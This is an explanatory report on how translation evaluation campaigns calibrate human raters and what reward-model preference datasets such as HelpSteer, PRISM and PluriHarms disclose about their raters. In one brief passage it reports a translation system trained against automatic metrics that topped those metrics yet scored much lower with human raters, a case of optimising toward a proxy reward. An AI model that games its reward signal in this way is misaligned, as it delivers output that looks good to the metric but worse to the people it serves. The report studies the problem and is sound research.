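# Rater calibration methods from translation evaluation applied to human feedback training

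## How human ratings are used to rank translation systems and to train reward models

Rater calibration is any procedure that makes the scores of different people comparable. It matters wherever one person may give a 70 to something another person would give an 85. In machine translation, the organizers of public competitions have people score translations and rank the competing systems by the results. In the training of chatbots and other language models, developers have people judge responses and use those judgments to fit a reward model, which gives any response a number representing its quality. Translation researchers have worked on the problem of inconsistent raters for two decades and have published their methods. Reward-model developers work with similar data but publish far less about how they handle it. This report uses "rater" for the people whom papers in the two fields call annotators,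 labelers, assessors or evaluators.

### One evaluation at WMT

The main competition takes place at the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, still called WMT from its years as a workshop. The organizers release texts, teams submit their systems' translations, and raters score them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures for a typical case, the 2025 English-to-Estonian contest.

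The English texts were newspaper opinion pieces, threads from the social network Mastodon, two chapters of an amateur story and transcripts of YouTube clips, among other material, with about 9,000 words of each type. The organizers cut them into segments, mostly of around 100 words, each of which receives one score. About forty systems translated everything, which was more than the organizers could pay people to read. They used automatic metrics to pick 18 systems, added a translation by human professionals as a nineteenth entry, and kept the half of the source texts on which the translations differed most.

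Eight professional translators rated the translations in tasks of about an hour. Each task covered one kind of text and included outputs from several systems. Raters marked the errors in each segment, then scored it from 0 to 100. Each segment was rated twice, for a total of 7,220 ratings, or 380 per system. At 90 seconds per rating, that is about 180 hours of work.

A system's score is the average of its segment scores, so no single segment score affects the ranking much. Among the nineteen averages, the human translation's was highest at 83.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was second at 78.8, and the lowest was 32.4. Two systems with 72.6 and 72.2 shared third and fourth place because the difference between their scores was not statistically significant.

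### Direct assessment, MQM and ESA

WMT has used three main scoring formats, and one example can illustrate all of them. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the English sentence "I've entered the burrata dimension", which a system translated into German as "ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben". The German verb is wrong because it means typing something in, such as a password, and the sentence needs the verb for going into a place.

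In direct assessment (DA), a rater reads a translation and scores it by moving a slider between 0 and 100. The record holds the score but not the rater's reason for it. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang and Toral, 2019) describes how WMT used DA from 2016 to 2018. Raters compared the output with a human reference translation, so they did not need to know the source language. The organizers converted each rater's scores to z-scores, which measure distance from that rater's own average, and then averaged the z-scores for each system.

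Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the rater gives no overall score. Professional translators mark each error and give it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity, and a formula calculates the score from these marks. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proposed a version for WMT in which a major error adds 5 penalty points, a minor one 1 point, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse adds 25. Dropping the comma from "Let's eat, grandma" changes the meaning, so it counts as a major error, while the wrong style of quotation mark adds only 0.1. In the burrata sentence, the wrong verb spoils both the participle and its auxiliary, and the rater marked both. Two major errors would score −10 and two minor ones −2, although there is really only one mistake. A text twice as long with the same density of errors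 also gets twice the penalty.

Error span annotation (ESA) combines the error marking of MQM with the slider of direct assessment. The rater marks errors as minor or major, without categories, and then scores the segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. In a trial limited to English-to-German, with 13 sets of translations, Kocmi and colleagues found that ESA put 94.9% of the system pairs in the same order as WMT's expert MQM ratings. A new round of MQM matched the same percentage, but its raters typically took 49 seconds per segment, compared with 34 for ESA, and needed MQM training, which doubled their hourly wage.

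WMT used several other methods before ESA. In 2006 and 2007 raters gave separate scores for adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and fluency. From 2008 to 2016 the official method was ranking, in which a rater put several outputs for the same sentence in order. Ranking took less effort than scoring and produced better agreement, but the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of systems (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022, *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*). WMT's overview slides for 2016 list both ranking and direct assessment, and direct assessment became the official method in 2017, which is why papers differ on the year of the change. In 2022 the organizers added written descriptions of what the points on the scale mean. ESA followed in 2024 (Kocmi, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*),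 and WMT announced a contrastive form of evaluation for 2026 (WMT, 2026).

### From a prompt to a trained policy

Human ratings enter language-model training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish" and shows one poem from each of two chatbots. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, but a rater can still say which is better. Developers collect these judgments in several ways. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no option for a tie. Other interfaces allow ties, and some record only a thumbs up or down. A rater may also score a single response on its own, such as 4 out of 5. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on comparisons reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", and stores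 the scores separately.

The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced, so that it puts out one number instead of the next word. Write *r(x, y)* for the number it gives response *y* to prompt *x*. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual link between such numbers and comparisons in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers response *y*<sub>w</sub> to response *y*<sub>l</sub> depends only on the difference between their rewards:

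$$\Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \Pr(\text{rater prefers } y_w) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average over all pairs of

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change this loss, so the loss depends only on the difference in reward between responses to the same prompt. The best-fitting difference depends on how much raters agree. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, it is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whether the other 30% misread the question or genuinely preferred B.

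A developer who has scores rather than comparisons can train the reward model to predict them. With *s* for the score a rater gave, the usual choice is the squared error, again averaged over the data:

$$L_{\text{SE}} = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2$$

If the rater gave a 4 and the model predicts 3.4, the squared-error loss is 0.36. When several raters score the same response, the best prediction is the mean of their scores. The absolute level of each score matters, so a rater who scores every response half a point too high raises the target by half a point on each response that no one else scored.

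The last step is to train the language model itself, called the policy in this setting. The policy writes responses to prompts, and the reward model scores them in place of human raters, who never see them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Most developers subtract a penalty from the score if the policy drifts too far from the starting model.

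### Why two raters give different scores

Suppose two raters read the same translation, or the same chatbot answer, and one gives it 80 and the other 60. Four different things may lie behind the gap, and a simple equation keeps them apart. Let *s*<sub>ij</sub> be the score that rater *j* gives item *i*, and *q*<sub>i</sub> the quality on which raters would agree on average:

$$s_{ij} = b_j + a_j\,(q_i + d_{ij}) + e_{ij}$$

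The term *b*<sub>j</sub> is the rater's offset, meaning their general leniency or severity. Freitag and colleagues gave six professional translators nearly equal shares of the same English-to-German job, with the same number of segments from every system. The raters' average penalties should have been about equal, but they ranged from 1.69 points per segment for the most lenient rater to 2.45 for the most severe. For Chinese to English, where the translations were worse, the range was 3.50 to 6.27. An offset is the easiest of the four to correct if raters have some items in common. Licht and colleagues had every rater score one fixed set of sentence pairs with a known consensus score. If the consensus is 3.0 and a rater's average on that set is 3.2, they subtract 0.2 from that rater's other scores.

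The factor *a*<sub>j</sub> is the rater's scale. One rater gives a poor translation 60 and a good one 80, and another gives the same two 20 and 95. They agree on the order and may have the same average over a day's work, but the second rater's preference counts almost four times as much in a pooled average.

Random error, *e*<sub>ij</sub>, is the part of a score that would change if the same person rated the same item again, and it includes slips, fatigue and guesses. It can be large. When Kocmi and colleagues had raters repeat their ESA work after two months, the new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.40, while the correlation between two separate groups of raters was 0.48. Much of the apparent disagreement between raters may therefore be each rater's own inconsistency.

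The remaining term, *d*<sub>ij</sub>, is real disagreement, a lasting difference of opinion about this particular item. The rater would give the same verdict tomorrow and could defend it. An example from the study by Freitag and colleagues shows how far such opinions can diverge. Linguists had reworded an existing German translation as freely as they could. WMT's raters, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked the result last of ten entries, but the professionals who did the MQM rating ranked it third, above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues explain the gap by saying that less expert raters favour literal translations, which are easier to check.

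In real data, the four are mixed together. When an MT researcher re-examined the English-to-Serbian ratings from WMT25, raters had left some nonexistent words unmarked and had lowered the score for them little or not at all, which looks like carelessness. Other segments were in the Latin alphabet although the task called for Cyrillic. Raters had marked every word in these segments as wrong, but their scores ranged from 10 to 90. Perhaps some raters considered the alphabet a serious error and others a minor one, or perhaps the same rater was inconsistent. One score per rater and segment isn't enough to tell. The distinction matters because careless errors should be removed, while an honest opinion may be what the developer of a reward model wants to know.

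### Hundreds of ratings per system, a few per response

Both fields have all four problems, but WMT reduces random error by averaging many ratings of each system, a remedy that reward modelling mostly lacks. If random error alone gives scores a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of *n* independent ratings has a standard error of 20/√*n*. That is about 1 point for the 380 ratings of an Estonian system, 11.5 points for three ratings, and 20 points for one.

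Even hundreds of ratings can be too few to rank systems that are close in quality. Freitag and colleagues estimated that an MQM ranking needed 951 ratings per system for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English, to reach an expected rank correlation of 0.9 with the ranking from the full data. Averaging also does not remove an error that raters share. The paraphrased German translation came last on an average of several hundred ratings, and more raters of the same kind would only have made that result more certain.

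A reward model has to score each new response separately, and its training data often include only one to three judgments per item. If individual raters pick the better response 80% of the time, the majority vote of three such raters is still wrong about 10% of the time. Random errors on similar items partly cancel during training because one set of parameters has to fit all the items, but a consistent offset, such as a rater's leniency, may not. If a lenient rater scored most of the answers about cooking, a reward model trained on the raw scores will rate cooking answers too high, and nothing in the data will show that the rater was the cause.

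Errors in a reward model, unlike errors in a ranking, also affect the policy trained on it. For example, the developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation system at WMT25, trained it with automatic metrics as the reward, including XCOMET, a model trained to imitate human ratings. Automatic metrics then ranked the system first in all but one language pair, but the human raters for Estonian put it in a tie for fifth, more than eight points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the training signal explains the gap.

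## How current reward-model datasets collect and combine judgments

WMT publishes its Serbian ratings from WMT25, so outsiders can re-examine them, but few reward-model developers publish theirs. Lambert calls preference data the most opaque part of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. He cites NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples of human data published with an account of how it was collected. Academic groups have released several more datasets. Some of these datasets show which scores came from the same rater, while others contain only anonymous scores or the group's combined verdict.

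### The 2022 datasets

OpenAI and Anthropic published influential early accounts of how they collected human judgments in 2022. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test in which candidates ranked responses and flagged sensitive text. It favoured candidates whose answers matched its researchers' own. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Anthropic collected its helpfulness and harmlessness data, usually called HH-RLHF, from crowdworkers. Its staff spot-checked the workers' writing but did not select them by agreement, and later found that the workers agreed with Anthropic researchers only about 63% of the time.

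Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. If two people pick the better response independently and with equal skill, 73% agreement means that each is right about 84% of the time, and 63% agreement means about 75%. The public HH-RLHF files contain one chosen and one rejected conversation per pair but don't identify who chose, so nobody can use them to tell careless workers from those with different tastes.

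### HelpSteer: several raters, one combined judgment

NVIDIA had a single rater score each response in its first HelpSteer dataset. For the next one, it recruited about 1,000 people in the United States through the contractor Scale AI (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2*). At least three of them scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each rater scored two responses to the same prompt one after the other, which encouraged them to keep the two scores in proportion. If the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more raters scored the response.

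Wang and colleagues measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Kappa for helpfulness started at 0.465. NVIDIA and Scale AI then clarified the guidelines, had people review every rating at least twice, and removed raters whom Scale AI did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others. They kept the three scores closest together out of up to five per response. Kappa rose to 0.706, and then to 0.791 when NVIDIA discarded the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points. Across all stages, they excluded about half of the ratings.

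Some of that improvement comes from the selection itself. Any five scores between 0 and 4 include three that lie within 2 points of one another, even if the raters scored at random. The final kappa therefore measures agreement among the retained scores, and a new rater would probably agree with them less. Removing raters for low agreement has a similar drawback, because it can remove careful raters with unusual opinions as well as careless ones.

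The same raters also compared the two responses directly, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes. They could rate either response "slightly better", "better" or "much better", coded from −3 to 3 with no zero for a tie, or mark neither response as valid. NVIDIA again kept the three closest judgments, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. It dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three judgments spanned more than 2 points. For example, if raters gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so NVIDIA would drop the pair.

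NVIDIA also left out of training another 22% of pairs, whose average judgment rounded to zero. For instance, judgments of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33. Because the scale has no zero, three judgments that span no more than 2 points can favor different responses only if they are split between −1 and 1, the two "slightly better" judgments. Together, the two rules therefore leave only pairs on which all the retained raters preferred the same response. These 7,118 pairs contain none of the split votes that would have kept some of the trained reward model's reward differences small. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences and 0.878 for the final set.

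NVIDIA applied nearly the same rules on a larger scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied raters for general, scientific and coding prompts, and another company, Translated, supplied raters for prompts in 13 languages other than English. Raters needed a relevant degree for scientific prompts, experience as a software engineer for coding prompts, and fluency in the language for multilingual prompts. Raters could search the internet but could not use language models.

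Scale AI's raters mostly judged one response "better" than the other, whereas the combined judgments of Translated's raters cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to be more decisive, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. The first would be a difference in how raters use the scale, and the second a real difference in the items. The two explanations can't be separated using the published data, because each company rated its own prompts. If both groups had rated one shared set, as Licht and colleagues arranged for translation, the gap on that set would have shown how much of the difference came from the raters.

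In an example record from the public description of NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* dataset, three raters compared two answers to a JavaScript exercise. The record lists their scores of −1, −3 and −2, each with a sentence of explanation, and a combined preference of −2. The example records contain no rater identifiers, so users cannot tell whether the rater who wrote "much better" here does so on every task.

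Data preparation can discard the strength of a preference before training. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* prepares the data for direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. The code checks only the sign of the combined preference, so −1 and −3 both become "response 1 chosen, response 2 rejected". When the combined preference is zero, the code enters response 1 as both chosen and rejected, so the pair provides no training signal.

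### Datasets that identify the rater

Other groups collected judgments to study how people differ, and kept each person's scores separate. PRISM is the largest such collection of slider ratings discussed here. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking adults, born in 75 countries, through the survey platform Prolific. The participants filled in a questionnaire about themselves and their values, then talked with language models about topics they chose. They received no instructions on what makes a response good.

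In the first turn of a conversation, up to four models answered the participant's prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show the number. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two responses at each turn. A pseudonymous identifier links each of the 68,371 scores to the rater's profile. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the data in experiments on fine-tuning models to individual users.

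*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) has fewer raters and far fewer items, but every rater judged every item. The 100 raters, all in the United States, scored how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to help with each of 150 requests. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by one about trafficking children. Most of the requests were borderline cases that a search algorithm had picked from about 62,000 written by a language model.

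Li and colleagues also included control items. Three told the rater to give a score in a certain range, such as 40 to 60. Eight of the original 108 participants failed at least one of these and were excluded. Six other control items were plainly harmful or harmless requests. The remaining raters gave the harmful ones an average score of 92 and the harmless ones 7, so as a group they understood the scale. Scoring these easy items correctly does not show that a rater is consistent on borderline requests.

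MultiPref and Community Alignment record choices instead of scores. Miranda and colleagues released MultiPref with *Hybrid Preferences* (2024). Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of responses, and the published data include each person's identifier and choice. For Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues presented in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), people in five countries picked the best of four responses. The developers generated the four responses to express different values, because ordinary samples from one model tend to be similar. Most items have one rater, but some prompts went to ten or more.

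### The datasets side by side

| Dataset | Raters | Judgments per item | Scale | Screening and control items | Rater identifiers | Combined judgment | Dropped for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 ratings | About 1,000 in the US | 3 to 5 | 0 to 4 on five qualities | Two human reviews of each rating; raters with low agreement removed | Not stated | Mean of the closest three | About 10% of samples in the last step, after removal of outlying scores |
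| HelpSteer2-Preference | Same pool | 3 to 5 | Six degrees of preference, or "neither valid" | As above | Not stated | Rounded mean of the closest three | 10% for wide spread; 22% for a mean near zero |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 from 77 countries and regions | 3 to 5 | As above | Degree, work experience or fluency for specialist prompts | None in the example records | Rounded mean of the closest three | Pairs with wide spread; zeros published but not used in training |
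| PRISM | 1,500 English speakers | 1 | Hidden slider, 1 to 100 | Adults only | Yes, with profiles | None | Nothing |
| PluriHarms | 100 in the US | 100 | 0 to 100 | Reading test, 3 attention checks, 6 clear-cut requests | Yes, with profiles | None | Nothing |
| MultiPref | Crowdworkers and experts | 4 | Five options, including a tie | Separate pool of experts | Yes | None | Nothing |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | Mostly 1; 10 or more for some prompts | Best of four | Recruitment by country | Yes | None | Nothing |

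Most calibration methods from translation evaluation need either multiple judgments per item or a way to link each rater's judgments, and several need both. The HelpSteer datasets, which NVIDIA built for training reward models, have multiple judgments per item but no published way to link those from the same rater. PRISM has that link but only one judgment per item. MultiPref has both, though with four raters per pair. PluriHarms has both in full, but covers only 150 requests and no responses.

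Users of the HelpSteer data can average scores, measure agreement and set aside disputed items. They can't standardize scores per rater, because the data NVIDIA published doesn't let them compute each rater's mean. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fits a separate correction for each PRISM rater but had to group HelpSteer2 scores by prompt instead, which answers a different question. Scale AI must have known who gave which score, since it removed individuals for low agreement.

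Rater identifiers would also be more useful in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer3. HelpSteer2 has about 64 retained helpfulness scores per rater, assuming they are evenly divided. The scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so a rater's average would have a standard error of roughly 0.16 if prompts were assigned at random. HelpSteer3 has fewer than 19 published judgments per rater, so each rater's average would be much less reliable.

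PRISM has about 46 scores per person, which allows per-rater standardization. However, participants chose their own prompts and then continued with the model they preferred. Someone with a low average may be a severe rater or may have asked about subjects that the models handle badly, and subtracting the average would remove both effects. WMT tasks limit this problem because the organizers choose the texts and give each rater output from several systems. PRISM has no control task that could serve the same purpose. The closest substitute is a group of almost identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven non-religious participants happened to ask.

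Every PluriHarms rater scored the same 150 requests, so a difference between two raters' averages cannot come from the items. It can still include real disagreement, because a rater who considers most borderline requests dangerous will have a high average. In one analysis, Li and colleagues estimated a separate intercept for each rater, which models rater offset. PluriHarms is the only dataset in the table where the full correction used by Licht and colleagues could be repeated.

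In MultiPref, a user can compare each annotator with the other three who judged the same pairs, and check whether experts and crowdworkers differ. Community Alignment allows similar comparisons on its shared prompts. Z-scores adjust for differences in the average and spread of people's scores, so they do not apply when people choose the best response instead of scoring each one. Users can still use the annotator identifiers to check whether a few people's choices dominate the data.

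None of these datasets includes planned repeats for measuring each rater's consistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that the same person rarely judges the same output twice in widely used preference datasets. They could study consistency in PRISM and PluriHarms only because PRISM contains some accidental repeats and PluriHarms contains some closely similar requests. They found considerable inconsistency in both.

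### Models as raters

Language models now supply most of the labels in many pipelines. UltraFeedback and Nectar, two datasets from 2023, used GPT-4 in place of human raters. In their HelpSteer3 paper, Wang and colleagues consider this an improvement on crowd data with little quality control, but note that GPT-4 was only 86.0% accurate on RewardBench, a test of about 3,000 response pairs with known winners. It also favours its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. OpenAI's terms restrict commercial use of such labels.

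Two later datasets, Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, both from 2024, combine datasets labelled by people, including HelpSteer2, with others labelled by models. For Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025), developers assembled 40 million pairs, had people verify a small part of them, and used language models guided by those verified pairs to label the rest. Some pairs can be labelled without a judge. Lambert describes pairs in which the preferred response is a correct solution to a mathematics problem and the other is an incorrect one, or the preferred response was written under an instruction such as "use only lowercase" and the other was written without it.

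Benchmark results do not show which source is better. Wang and colleagues report 94.1% on RewardBench for their best model trained on HelpSteer2 and its preferences, and 93.8% for a Skywork model, but the two models also differ in size and base model. GPT-4 decided the correct answer for some of RewardBench's hard chat pairs, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's labels.

Careful collection appears to matter, although the evidence is also indirect. When Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on different human datasets, it scored 88.8% with HelpSteer2 and 73.9% with HH-RLHF, which has about 16 times as many comparisons. It scored 66.1% with the first HelpSteer, which had one rater per response. HelpSteer2 also has newer prompts and responses from stronger models, so it is unclear from these figures how much the additional raters contributed.

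Using a single model to label everything removes one of the problems that rater calibration addresses, since there are no lenient and severe raters to reconcile. Developers can also easily measure the model's consistency by having it label the same items again. But any bias it has affects every label, including any preference for a response because of its position. Wang and colleagues cite position biases of 25% to 75% for early GPT-4 and Claude models used as judges. In HelpSteer2-Preference, human raters preferred the second response 5.1 percentage points more often than the first, and part of that gap may come from stronger models having written more of the second responses.

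### What laboratories do not disclose

The leading laboratories publish much less about their human data than NVIDIA does. Meta said it used more than a million binary comparisons for Llama 2. For Llama 3, it gave a single figure of 10 million samples for both preference data and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, and Wang and colleagues note that it added no further details. Such totals don't show how many people judged each pair, how well they agreed or what the developers discarded.

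One reason so little is published, according to Lambert, is that contracts often prevent buyers from releasing the data. A typical contract might cost about $500,000 and deliver the data in several batches, and buyers discard much of the first batches while they work out what they want. The buyer and vendor also agree on detailed instructions for raters, which outsiders normally don't see. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions but later removed them, and Lambert recovered a copy.

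Wang and colleagues observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still recruit human specialists, directly or through vendors, to judge responses. Recruitment alone does not show whether the companies insert control items, track individual raters or correct scores, though they may do all three. Lambert argues that without the raters' instructions and individual judgments, outsiders cannot check whether a trained model behaves as its developers told the raters it should.

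## Choosing a rating format and assigning items to raters

Before rating begins, the people running a study have to decide how raters will evaluate each item and which rater will get it. Good choices prevent errors that are hard to correct later.

### What cancels when one rater judges both outputs

Suppose rater *j* scores two outputs for the same source text or prompt. In the equation for a single score, the offset *b*<sub>j</sub> is the same for both, so it disappears from the difference:

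$$s_{1j} - s_{2j} = a_j\big[(q_1 - q_2) + (d_{1j} - d_{2j})\big] + (e_{1j} - e_{2j})$$

A lenient rater might give the better of two outputs 85 and the worse one 75, while a severe rater gives them 65 and 55. Both raters put the outputs 10 points apart. But if the severe rater scores only the better output and the lenient rater scores only the worse one, the worse output gets the higher score, 75 against 65.

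The rater's scale, *a*<sub>j</sub>, still multiplies the difference. If raters only say which output is better, the scale largely drops out, because it affects the size of the difference but not its direction. However, this also discards the size, so an answer preferred for its punctuation counts as much as one preferred for avoiding a dangerous mistake. Options such as "slightly better" and "much better" recover some information about size, but they also bring back some of the scale's effect, because people differ in how readily they choose "much better".

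No format removes real disagreement, because a rater who dislikes long answers will dislike them in any interface. Random error also remains, and it grows when one score is subtracted from another. If the two scores have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 20 points, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of about 28. Seeing both outputs together may reduce this error, because a rater who finds a mistake in one can look for it in the other.

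| Format | Rater offset | Rater scale | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores from different raters | Stays | Stays | Kept, mixed with rater effects |
| Separate scores, same rater for both outputs | Cancels in the difference | Stays | Kept |
| Scores given side by side | Cancels in the difference | Stays | Kept, but neighbouring outputs may affect it |
| Choice with degrees of preference | Cancels | Partly stays | Partly kept |
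| Plain choice | Cancels | Largely drops out | Lost |

A choice between two outputs also doesn't show whether both are good or both are bad. Scores can show this, but their accuracy is limited by the raters' offsets (their tendencies to score consistently high or low).

### Three formats tested on the same translations

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three rating formats. In ordinary MQM, raters marked the errors in one translation at a time. In side-by-side MQM, they marked the errors in two translations of the same text shown together. In side-by-side ranking, they marked no errors and only judged whether the two translations were about the same or one was better or much better.

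Eight professional translators rated news translations from Chinese to English, and ten rated news translations from English to German. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats. For each language pair, Song and colleagues chose five pairs of systems with similar scores on an automatic metric, since those are the hardest to rank. They left out the segments rated by one Chinese-to-English translator who had marked far more errors than the others, which reduced that set from 377 segments to 220.

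| Result | MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Side-by-side ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English to German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| Shared errors marked alike, Chinese to English | 26.8% | 67.5% | No marking |
| Shared errors marked alike, English to German | 45.1% | 78.7% | No marking |
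| System pairs with a significant difference, out of 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Agreement here means Krippendorff's alpha computed on which translation each rater preferred, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was low in every format, and the only large improvement came from side-by-side MQM for German.

The gain in consistency was larger. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, raters using ordinary MQM marked the same words in both only about a quarter of the time. If a rater marks an error in one translation but misses it in the other, the two seem to differ in quality, which may be why ordinary MQM produced so few ties.

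The change of format may not explain the whole gain. The ordinary MQM ratings date from 2023 and the others from 2024, so the raters had already seen the texts and had more experience. Consistency also rose between translations that never appeared together, from 26.8% to 46.9% for Chinese to English and from 45.6% to 63.5% for English to German. Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons sharpened the raters' standards, but practice could have had the same effect.

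Side-by-side ranking costs about a third less than MQM, by their estimate. In their significance tests, it separated more system pairs than either form of MQM (last row of the table), although they warn that its coarse scale and frequent ties make small differences hard to detect. It reversed the order of one German pair, but that difference was not significant. Ranking therefore seems a good choice when only the order of the systems matters. It doesn't record what was wrong with the losing translation, information a developer may want for training.

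### Scoring several outputs on one screen

WMT's newest format keeps ESA's 0-to-100 scores but shows raters several translations at once. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 38 documents from WMT25, each with ten English-to-Japanese translations, one of them by a human professional. Professional translators marked the errors in every translation and scored it, with one to four translations on screen at a time.

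Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing raters three translations per screen. Raters took 77.8 seconds per segment with one translation per screen, 55.4 with two, 53.7 with three, and 59.3 with four. At the three-translation speed, the same budget pays for about 45% more ratings than with one. The average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation was 20 points with one translation on the screen, 17 with three, and 19 with two or four. Showing three translations made the ranking hardly more stable. Rankings from part of the data had an average correlation with the full ranking of 0.813 with three translations and 0.802 with one. When asked how many translations they could handle, raters gave answers from two to four.

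Better instructions helped nearly as much as the side-by-side display. In a smaller trial with one translation per screen, Zouhar and colleagues replaced WMT's usual ESA instructions with clearer ones, a detailed tutorial, and a scale in steps of 5 that described each range of scores. For example, 45 to 60 meant the translation was usable only after substantial revision. The average gap between raters fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, although each segment took 16 seconds longer. A developer who has to show responses one at a time could still make these changes.

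When raters score translations side by side, each score could depend on the other translations on the screen. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation scored about half a point lower when the others were stronger, and that its position on the screen made very little difference. Both effects were small compared with the score differences between most systems. Song and colleagues had raters score GPT-4's German translations twice in side-by-side MQM, each time alongside a different set of translations, and the average scores were almost the same.

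The number of translations on the screen affected the overall range of scores. The best and worst systems were 22.4 points apart on average when raters saw one translation at a time, and 18.7 points apart when they saw three. The human translation rose from fifth place to third. Some of this may be due to which documents raters saw in each condition, but the differences are still a reason not to pool scores collected with different numbers of translations on the screen.

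### Giving each rater a fair mix

When outputs appear one at a time, a study can still get much of the benefit of a comparison by having each rater score the same share of every system's outputs. Suppose system A deserves an average of 80 and system B an average of 76. One rater scores everything 5 points too high and another 5 points too low. If each rates half of each system's outputs, the averages are still 80 and 76. If the lenient rater gets 70% of A's outputs and 30% of B's, the averages become 82 and 74, which doubles the gap. With the shares reversed, both systems average 78. Unbalanced assignment also distorts z-scores, since a rater who receives outputs mostly from weak systems will have a low average without being severe.

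In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) measured how much the assignment of items to raters matters. They had professional translators use MQM to rate the output of 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems. Three raters judged every output, for a total of nearly 140,000 segment ratings. Riley and colleagues then simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings under different assignment rules.

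They judged each rule by how often its results would repeat across pairs of simulated studies that followed it. If the first study finds that A is significantly better than B and C significantly better than D, the second must also rank A above B and C above D, though its differences need not be significant. The stable ranking probability is the share of study pairs in which the second study keeps the order of every significant difference found in the first.

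Riley and colleagues compared three ways of assigning outputs to raters. In the first, any rater could receive any output. In the second, each rater received equal numbers of outputs from every system, but possibly for different source documents. In the third, one rater received every system's output for the same document. Balancing the systems made rankings much more stable, and keeping all outputs for a document together usually made them more stable still. For English to German, keeping them together roughly doubled the probability of a stable ranking compared with unrestricted assignment.

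Balancing the number of outputs each rater scores from each system deals with a rater who is severe about everything, but not with one who is severe only about slang and happens to get one system's social-media posts and another system's news. If the rater sees every system's output for each post, the severity affects all the systems alike.

The results on workload were less clear. Equal shares gave more stable rankings for German, but very unequal shares did so for Chinese. Riley and colleagues attribute this to how the Chinese raters agreed. Across all the documents that two raters had both judged, the Chinese raters' system rankings had a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for German. On single documents, the Chinese raters agreed less than the German raters, at 0.29 compared with 0.40. A Chinese rater who judged many documents therefore reached much the same ranking as any other,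 while small shares left more to chance. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, together with training to reduce the noise. They also note that a stable ranking can be wrong, because a method may repeat the same bias every time.

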